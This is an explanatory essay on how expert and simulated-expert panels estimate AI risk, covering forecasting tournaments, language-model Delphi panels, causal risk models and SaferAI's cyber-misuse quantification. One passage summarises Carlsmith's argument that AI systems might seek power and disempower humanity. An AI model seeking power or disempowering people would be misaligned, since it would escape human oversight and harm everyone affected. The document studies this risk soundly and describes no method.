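In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) put it at 0.38%.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly, to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The organisers found the 11 concerned participants, all specialists, through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, where many people worry about AI. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of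 an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

The organisers selected people for their disagreement, so the gap does not show how far apart specialists and forecasters are in general. It does show how much the mix of a panel could matter. Suppose an analyst draws 11 people from these two groups, and each answers with the final median of his or her group:

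| | 5 concerned, 6 sceptics | 6 concerned, 5 sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2% | 11% |
| Geometric mean (not rescaled) | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median | 0.12% | 20% |

Replacing one sceptic with a concerned participant multiplies the median by 167 but changes the mean by only a fifth. In the example where a fifth expert joins the other four, the median was the most stable of the three rules. The median limits the effect of one unusual member, but it is the worst choice when the panel has two camps of nearly equal size.

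Discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the camps, even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Some estimates changed for reasons outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

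The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change their minds. The best question for bringing the groups together was about tests of whether AI systems can operate autonomously. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may have expected their peers to respond to new evidence or simply to follow one another, but in either case, answers from people who watch the same peers are not independent.

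The gap between the sceptics and the concerned depended far more on the choice of outcome than on discussion. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation. When the organisers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. How divided a panel looks can therefore depend heavily on which outcome variable it is asked about.

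The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent figures from the panel's ninth survey (19 May to 10 June 2026). Each group estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters gave the highest figure here, so an analyst cannot correct for a panel's composition by assuming that they always see less risk.

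The survey also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two experts accept both figures and consider no other speeds possible. If one thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and the other thinks 90%, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, but an analyst who asked only for the overall figure would conclude that they disagree about how dangerous it is.

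The analyst should make the speed of progress a separate variable in the causal graph and ask the experts for the risk at each speed. Engineers and economists might then supply most of the judgments about speed, and security specialists the judgments about harm. Replacing one specialist would affect only part of the model, and the analyst could use a leave-one-out analysis to find which part.

### One language model playing every expert

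Some researchers now replace the panel with a language model that plays several experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, give five copies of a model different personas, such as an engineer who takes malware apart and a security compliance officer. The five then go through a Delphi, and another copy summarises their answers between rounds.

The personas made little difference. On questions about ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. In a separate test on writing malicious software, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialist personas with five identical "superforecaster" personas. This changed one model's average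 estimates by 3.0 points and another's by 1.9. Two panels of human experts had differed by 16.6 points on the same questions.

Using five personas is therefore closer to asking one expert five times than to assembling a panel. As with a human panel, a small spread after discussion does not show that the answers are accurate. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from differences between models, not from the final spread.

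Using several models helps, but they can make the same mistake. One question was about the amount a ransomware victim pays when they do pay, and it included the facts that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. In each of two panels, run on models from different companies, four of the five personas started from $165,000, the average over all attacks. A human analyst traced the error through the written reasoning. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Leaving out either model would not have exposed the problem, because both had misread the question the same way.

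In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) gave a single model far more control. In this study, which has not been peer reviewed, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts on Germany's energy transition. It chose 15 variables with three possible values each and filled in a cross-impact matrix with 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross instructed the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach a consensus on every item. The same model then played ten stakeholders, who chose one of the scenarios the matrix produced.

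A reader can look up the argument behind any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. This is seldom possible with a human workshop. But the study does not compare the matrix with one from human experts. Its main robustness test adds random errors to the scores, which would not reveal a consistent bias, such as overrating the power of government policy.

Ross and Ross suggest changing the simulated panel, for example from campaigners to industry representatives, to see how its composition affects the chosen scenario. This would show how the model portrays each group. If either portrayal is crude, adding more personas of that kind will repeat the same caricature. A few interviews with real members of each group would help check the simulated answers, particularly the scores that most affect the result.

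They also mention a cheaper improvement, a council in which a different model plays each expert. An analyst could then leave out one model at a time, as she would leave out one person. If removing one model changes the recommended action, she has found a disagreement to investigate. If nothing changes, the models may still have learned the same mistake from the same texts. She would therefore need some human experts whose knowledge comes from elsewhere, such as people who have investigated real attacks.

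## Causal models of AI risk built from expert judgment

Researchers have been building causal models of AI risk from expert judgment since at least 2017. Touzet and colleagues divide the work into mapping the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, and estimating how likely and how harmful each path is. In the models below, a small team usually fixed the causal steps before outside experts gave any estimates, so those experts could dispute the estimates but had few chances to dispute the steps.

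### Early models

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) models a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom thinks that an AI far more capable than people could easily have disastrous goals, and Goertzel thinks this is much less likely. The paper's model, ASI-PATH, multiplies six probabilities to get the chance of a catastrophe, and the dispute concerns three of them. Baum and his colleagues drew the graph and chose numbers to represent the two positions. They call these numbers illustrative, so the model is useful for locating the disagreement but not for measuring its size.

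The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks, 2021–22) mapped a much larger part of the debate. Its members turned published arguments into a diagram of hypotheses and the links between them, so they too supplied the structure. They also considered ways to elicit structure from others, including card sorting, in which each expert groups cards naming concepts in a way that makes sense to her. Different groupings would show that experts divide up the subject differently, but an analyst would still have to ask which concepts influence which. When the project published *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, it had not yet used its methods with outside experts.

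In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith supplies both the structure and the numbers. He breaks the risk into six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. He puts the probability at 65% that advanced AI systems that plan and act become feasible, 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, and 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He then puts it at 65% that some unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways, 40% that they disempower all of humanity, and 95% that this is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

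Froolow's *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) recalculated this chain using a range of values for each premise instead of a single figure. Suppose that each of the two 40% premises is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, and the others stay the same. The four combinations give a risk of 0.3%, 2.2%, 2.2% and 15.7%. Their mean is still 5.1%, but three of the four are less than half of that. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

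The mean matters more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss depends on it. The mean stays the same only if the uncertainties are independent. If one outlook determines the probabilities of both premises, so that they are either both 10% or both 70%, the mean rises to 8%.

### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed procedure in 2025. Murray and colleagues describe six steps:

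1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a "baseline" world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take at different levels of those indicators.
6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for the yearly damage.

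*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state's spies stealing secrets. The team started with hundreds of possible combinations of attacker type, target type and method, then dropped those that were unrealistic, historically rare, similar to others or unlikely to change much with AI. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds.

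Each model multiplies four factors. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making this kind of attack | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1 |
| Expected yearly damage | $50 million | $144 million | 2.88 |

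The researchers modelled the chance of success separately, using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack, and they assumed that each one either succeeds or fails completely. Each expert estimates the chance that a tactic succeeds given that the previous one did. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, provided that success at one tactic implies success at all the earlier ones.

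Where a step can be carried out in several ways, the model needs a rule for combining them. Suppose one way into a network works 30% of the time and another, independently, works 20% of the time. If the attacker needs both to work, the chance of success is 6%. If the attacker can try both and needs only one to work, it is 44%. If trying one rules out the other, it is between 20% and 30%, depending on which the attacker picks. The rule for the second case, a noisy-OR without a leak term, gives no probability to unlisted ways in. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and omit the leak term for simplicity.

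Dividing an attack into more steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a safeguard would help most, but it also lets experts picture different attacks without noticing. One may imagine criminals who enter with a stolen password, and another criminals who break in through an unpatched server. The method of entry affects how easily the criminals can move around afterwards. Murray and colleagues warn that such estimates, when combined, may not describe any coherent attack. They therefore stop dividing a step when the choice of sub-steps would introduce more error than asking for one overall figure.

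Other researchers ask experts for less. As Murray and colleagues describe it, a method by Wisakanto and colleagues multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that harm follows. It reports likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude, so a result could stay in the same band despite the near-tripling in the table. Rodriguez and colleagues measure resources instead of probability. They asked experts which steps take up at least 10% of an attack's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. This shows which parts of an attack AI makes easier, but not how much more damage will follow.

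The SaferAI team filled in the baseline itself from incident reports, police and industry statistics, and case studies. One specialist then reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the suggested changes. To test this kind of review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with their explanations, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three false numbers. The test also doesn't show whether reviewers would notice an arrow missing from a model's structure, since they would have to think of it themselves rather than spot an error on the page.

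### Benchmark tasks as a measure of AI

The researchers linked the factors to AI using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. SaferAI wanted tasks that resembled real attacks, that AI systems could not yet all solve, and that could be ranked by difficulty. The Cybench tasks are ranked by how long the fastest human team needed. For BountyBench, the researchers had a language model judge difficulty in four ways, merged the rankings, and checked part of the result with a cybersecurity expert.

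The experts saw five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they assumed that it was the hardest task an AI system could solve more than nine times out of ten, that the system could also do every easier task, and that the attackers had full access to the system. They then estimated the factor, such as the chance that a criminal group could write a particular kind of malicious program.

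The same answers can therefore be used for later AI systems. Once somebody has tested a new system, an analyst can look up the risk at the matching level. The results for the "state of the art" use the best scores as of October 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The team also calculated the risk at "saturation", when an AI system can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

But each answer combines two judgments. An expert has to infer from one puzzle what else the AI system can do, and then infer what criminals would achieve with it. Two experts who answer 40% and 60% could disagree about either. An intermediate variable, such as whether the system can find flaws in unfamiliar software unaided, would separate the two judgments but require more questions. Experts have to infer the most for steps that neither benchmark tests. Cybench and BountyBench do not measure how well a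 system deceives employees, for example, but the team used them for those steps too because it had nothing better.

Real AI systems also do not solve tasks in a fixed order. One may solve the tenth task and fail the sixth, so the analyst has to approximate its level before reading off the risk.

### Nine experts with fifty estimates each

The researchers questioned human experts about only one of the nine scenarios, in which a moderately skilled criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks under each of ten factors. The IDEA protocol requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert had to give written reasons and 200 numbers per round, compared with eight numbers for the small hacking network in the first section.

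The team limited the workload by not asking about probabilities that were already at least 85% without AI, since these could rise by a factor of at most 1.18. The work still took weeks or months. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds.

The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their differences over quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their differences over probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this is partly arithmetic, since a probability can't exceed 100%. If one expert estimates a probability at 40%, nobody can give a figure more than 2.5 times as high, but if she estimates the number of groups at 100, a colleague can answer 10,000. The closer agreement on probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts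 understand them better.

Some answers looked inconsistent. One expert gave a value for a factor that was a third of the baseline, as if AI made attackers much less effective. Murray and colleagues suggest that he may have ignored the baseline. He may instead have thought the baseline was too high, but the form had no separate place to say so. Another expert gave the same value for all five tasks. That expert may have been tired, or may have believed that something other than AI, such as the police, limits that factor. The analyst should ask the experts about such answers before treating them as mistakes, because either one could reflect a disagreement about the causal graph.

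The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, by calculating a rank correlation between the two for each expert. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were almost as sure of unusual answers as of ordinary ones. Murray and colleagues treat a low correlation as a possible sign of over- or underconfidence. But a low correlation could also come from an expert who has evidence that the others lack, and so has good reason to be confident in an unusual answer.

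### From answers to a distribution

The researchers then turned each expert's answers into a curve showing how likely the expert thinks each value is. For probabilities, they used Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can skew in either direction. For quantities, they used the PERT distribution, a stretched Beta distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest.

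A Monte Carlo simulation then calculates the damage many times, drawing values at random from these curves. Each run uses only one expert's answers. Together, the runs form a distribution for the expected yearly damage, in which the nine experts have equal weight.

This keeps the disagreement in the result, but mixes it with each expert's own uncertainty. The variance of the final distribution is the average variance of the experts' separate distributions plus the variance of their means. A wide result could come from nine people who are all unsure, in which case the official needs more research, or from two confident camps, in which case she needs to find out why they differ. Plotting one curve for each expert would show which case she is in.

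In the human panel's result, the mean was above the range containing the middle half of the runs, so at least three-quarters of the runs gave less than the mean. One expert with a much higher estimate could cause this. If eight experts expected damage of $100 million and the ninth expected $10 billion, the mean would be $1.2 billion and the middle half of the runs would all lie at $100 million. The same pattern could arise if all nine experts allowed for a small chance of enormous damage. Recalculating the mean without each expert in turn would distinguish these two explanations.

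The form of the questions also limits how well the distribution can represent disasters. Experts give ranges for the average damage per attack, but they can't easily judge by intuition how much a few extreme attacks add to that average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately and note that an official may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a certain amount.

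### Simulated experts for the other eight scenarios

For the remaining scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played the roles of five cybersecurity experts. They used a single round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. A human expert checked all the answers for plausibility.

The team compared the two kinds of panel on the ransomware scenario:

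| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk from AI | Much smaller, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
| Spread between experts | Smaller |
| Effect of a harder benchmark task | Sometimes a lower estimate |

The close match on probabilities is only partly reassuring, because moderate gaps between the simulated and human estimates multiply. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack each at half the human figure, their estimate of total damage is an eighth of the human estimate.

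Some of the gap may come from different views of what the benchmarks measure. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts were much more doubtful than the human experts that an AI system which solves every Cybench puzzle would help real criminals, because the benchmark contains only puzzles. That doubt is reasonable, and some human specialists may share it. In an earlier test, the simulated estimates followed the same trend as one human group's estimates but not another's, so there is no single human standard to match.

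A lower estimate for a harder task is inconsistent with the question, because a system that solves the harder task can also solve the easier one. The human panel's answers rose steadily with difficulty, but this may be partly because the panel saw all five tasks together, which makes it easy to give rising numbers without thinking much about each one.

### What the nine models gave

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased expected damage compared with the baseline. Email fraud by amateurs had the largest proportional increase, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's skill at writing personalised messages and gathering information about victims. Expected damage was much higher still at saturation. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

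The researchers divided each increase among the factors using Shapley values, a method for splitting a joint result among its contributors. When factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the sum of all the logarithms. In the invented example, the higher chance of success accounts for 44% of the increase, the extra attempts for 38% and the extra groups for 17%. In the real models, the largest contributor varied, but it was never the number of attempts. The simulated experts gave reasons for this such as the risk of attracting the police.

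The expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the ranges they gave. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, even one, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value stays the same. Suppose the baseline number of attacks has a lowest value of 10, a most likely value of 20 and a highest value of 200, which gives a PERT mean of 48. If a simulated expert keeps 20 as the most likely value but gives a range from 10 to 30, the mean falls to 20 and the expected damage drops by more than half.

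The same tendency could have lowered the estimates in the other scenarios without making them negative, so the ranking of the scenarios is also uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help set priorities. That seems reasonable within one scenario when the most important factor has a much larger estimate than the others. The reliability of comparisons between scenarios depends on whether the language model made similar errors in each.

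The models also hold defences fixed, because the team thinks attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. An expert who thinks a public hacking model will prompt firms to patch sooner can lower her figures for some of the steps, but the graph has no arrow to represent that effect.

### A Bayesian network for risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different decision, which is when to treat a risk as intolerable. At that point, called a risk threshold, a developer might have to delay a release or add safeguards. Most AI companies' cyber thresholds describe what an AI system can do. The company Magic, for example, names a tenfold fall in the cost of discovering unknown software flaws. Such thresholds don't measure the harm that would follow, and the paper proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate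 it.

The modeller would break a threshold into variables until the variables cover everything the threshold mentions. One variable might be the quality of the malicious programs that an AI system writes, with "expert-level" as one of its values. Data or expert elicitation would determine the arrows between variables, and the paper refers readers to a textbook for the methods. Jackson and colleagues expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer a few narrow questions. They work through AI-assisted email fraud as a case study and do not propose a single definitive threshold.

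They say more about the numbers, which would come from benchmarks, attempts by testers to misuse the system, incident records and experts. An expert's estimate would be treated as a number of observed cases, with more cases the more confident she is. Suppose she thinks 20% of AI-written programs are expert-level, with confidence worth 10 cases. If 12 of 30 tested programs are then found to be expert-level, the new estimate is (2 + 12) / 40, or 35%. If her confidence were worth 90 cases, it would be (18 + 12) / 120, or 25%.

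The method makes it easy to add data as they arrive, but if an expert is confident, new data can take a long time to change the estimate. A weight based on confidence would favour Ben, who gave narrow ranges in the earlier example of performance weights and was usually wrong. An analyst could instead base each expert's number of cases on how well they did on test questions. Cooke's method, one of several that Jackson and colleagues suggest for the elicitation, already collects that information.

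The network is meant to represent the current state of expert opinion on each uncertain quantity with a single probability distribution, so most of the disagreement between experts is lost before the calculation starts. SaferAI's simulation also produces a single distribution, but it keeps each expert's answers together until the end.

How much a disputed arrow matters depends on what the causal model is for. In the hacking example, one expert thinks that availability drives criminal use and another thinks that the groups leak the model, but both put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at 7.5%. If the threshold is 6%, a network with either graph would correctly show that the risk exceeds it. But restricting release helps only if the first graph is right, so a network that is good enough to detect a crossed threshold may still lead its users to choose a useless safeguard.

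Jackson and colleagues describe arrows both as probabilistic interactions and as causal relationships. Murray and colleagues use them for either precedence or direct influence. A panel would need a single definition, and that definition must be causal if the panel is to choose a safeguard.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on an expert workshop, treats this network and SaferAI's method as the two leading proposals. It notes that the network can include defences as variables. The expert who expects faster patching could then connect an arrow to one of these variables, if the modeller asks her for one.

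### Letting the panel draw the graph

None of these projects based its results on a graph drawn by a group of outside experts who disagreed. Baum and his colleagues, the MTAIR team and Carlsmith drew their own graphs, and SaferAI fixed its graphs before the nine experts began. Jackson and colleagues say experts could help structure future networks. SaferAI's reviewers could suggest changes to the baseline models, but Murray and colleagues worry that reviewers shown a finished model will stay close to it. They suggest that many experts could instead build models and then reach some consensus, though this would take more resources.

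Requiring consensus could hide the disagreements that the separate models revealed. A simulation like SaferAI's could instead pick an expert in each run and use her graph as well as her numbers. The results would then include disagreement about structure, and an analyst could still work out what each safeguard achieves under each expert's graph.

Adding one arrow to a causal graph can change the estimated value of a safeguard without changing the forecast. In SaferAI's graph, the number of attackers does not depend on their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect that easier attacks would attract more people. An expert who shares that view can allow for it by giving a higher number of groups. Suppose she and a colleague both accept the "With AI" column of the invented table, with 120 groups and yearly damage of $144 million. She thinks the 20 extra groups came because attacks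 now succeed more often, while he attributes them to other causes.

A safeguard then lowers the chance of success from 8% back to 5%. On his graph, the number of groups stays at 120, so the damage falls to $90 million and the safeguard saves $54 million a year. On her graph, the 20 groups also leave, so the damage falls to $75 million and the safeguard saves $69 million a year. If the safeguard costs $60 million, only she would buy it.

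The analyst can start from a shared graph and ask each expert which arrows she would add, remove or reverse. This takes less work than asking each of nine experts for a complete graph with its own 50 estimates, which would be too much for most panels. The analyst can then try rough numbers for each proposed change and collect careful estimates only for those that could alter the decision. For the arrow from success to the number of attackers, the analyst could ask how many groups there would be at three different success rates, which adds three estimates to the 50.

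## Whether such models of AI risk are reliable

An official who asks whether a model of AI risk is reliable could mean four different things:

- Repeatability: another panel, working in the same way, would get the same result.
- Coherence: the model's numbers are consistent with one another. A model in which a more capable AI system gives criminals less help fails this test, unless someone can explain why.
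- Calibration: events happen as often as the model's probabilities imply.
- Robustness: the recommended action stays the same when the inputs change within a plausible range.

A model can have some of these qualities and lack the others. If every panel relies on the same mistaken report, the results will be repeatable and perhaps coherent, but wrong. A badly calibrated model can still support robust advice if a safeguard is cheap enough to be worth buying under any plausible estimate.

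Calibration is the hardest quality to test, because large disasters are rare. Suppose the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is 7.5% in one model and 2.5% in another. The chance of ten years without such an attack is then 46% in the first model and 78% in the second. Ten years without one would therefore favour the second model by less than two to one.

Repeatability is easier to test, but it takes a second panel. SaferAI has made one comparison of this kind, between human and simulated experts, and the resulting estimates of increased risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Two human panels could also differ a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in experts' AI forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. If experts' estimates of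 a probability have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the averages of two nine-person panels drawn at random from the same pool will differ by more than 9 points about a third of the time.

### What someone who trusts the probabilities has to accept

Nobody can yet check the calibration of these models directly, so the case for trusting their probabilities is indirect. It needs four premises:

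1. Structured elicitation gives good estimates where somebody can check the answers.
2. Questions about AI risk are similar enough to the questions in those checks.
3. Splitting a question into parts improves the estimate.
4. The causal graph contains the paths that matter.

There is fairly good evidence that pooling experts' distributions and weighting experts by performance both reduce prediction errors. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found this across 49 studies with known answers. It is much less clear whether AI risk resembles the subjects of those studies.

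### Experts' record on AI forecasts

The best evidence on that question comes from forecasts about AI whose outcomes somebody now knows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament. For four questions about AI, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
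|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was. A forecaster who misjudged the general speed of AI would have got all four forecasts wrong, so these are not four independent failures. The participants were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so an analyst cannot correct their forecasts by assuming that all technology will arrive sooner.

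Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which supports the premise that pooling works. But the median did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

Experts also underestimated AI in more recent surveys. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best AI system would solve. The median expert answered 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had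 only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier systems had already solved three in total, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest.

The institute's spring 2026 survey used a different measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the highest estimate for any system was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

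These are errors about what AI can do, and some risk models are partly protected from them. SaferAI's estimates, for example, are tied to benchmark tasks, so if AI improves faster than expected, the analyst can switch to the estimates for a harder task. A model that estimates the total risk by 2030 doesn't have this protection, because an error about the speed of progress also makes its result wrong.

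The step from capability to harm remains almost untested. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance by 2030 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Nobody can score those answers, but the experts also forecast losses from cyber-enabled crime, which can be checked soon. The median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, compared with the nearly $21 billion the FBI recorded for 2025. The FBI's 2026 figure will be a useful check on the panel, although it will not show how much of the loss AI caused.

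In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The 2030 questions may reveal a connection. Until then, accuracy on test questions about next year's benchmarks is a poor basis for weighting experts on existential risk.

### Whether splitting a question helps

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested when people estimate a quantity better by splitting it into factors and multiplying. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and assigned them at random to answer either direct questions or questions split into parts. The table gives the typical error as a ratio, so 2 means that an estimate was twice or half the true value:

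| Quantity (for the United States unless stated) | Direct question | Split question |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
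| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six quantities are in the millions or billions, and splitting helped with five of them. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical improvement as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. For the four smaller quantities, splitting usually increased the error, and for Argentine immigrants it made the error almost ten times as large.

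MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting an estimate into parts helps when the whole is hard to estimate, people know the parts better than the whole, and the errors in the parts are not all in the same direction. Splitting failed for the question about immigrants because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole and their errors were not independent. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, repeats the warning that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

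The yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks is certainly large and hard to estimate, but the parts may be no easier. An expert may know as little about how much a puzzle-solving AI system would help criminals move through a company's network as about the total damage they would do. None of the ten problems involved estimating a small probability, so the experiments provide little evidence about chains of steps that end in a rare disaster.

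Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that such chains push estimates down. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky blames three habits. People revise their beliefs too little when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

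Experts can greatly underestimate an attack's chance of success if they ignore earlier successes when estimating each step. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an expert thinks the criminals are equally likely to be skilled, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or unskilled, with a 10% chance. If she answers 50% for every step, multiplying her answers gives the attack a 6% chance of success. But each success is evidence that the criminals are skilled, so her answers should be 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which give 33%. She may hesitate to give the higher answers because each looks overconfident on its own.

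Several readers disagreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so a critic has to show which probability is wrong instead of objecting to the number of stages. One recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project had often worked this way without apparent loss of accuracy. The Trump example is also a single case, which Yudkowsky chose after most of the result was known. An analyst should look for the three mistakes, but nobody has shown how often they occur in structured elicitation.

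*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that long lists of alternative routes can push estimates up in the same way. If a disaster could happen by any of ten independent routes and an expert gives each a 5% chance, the chance of disaster is about 40%. If the right figure for each route is 1%, the chance of disaster is under 10%.

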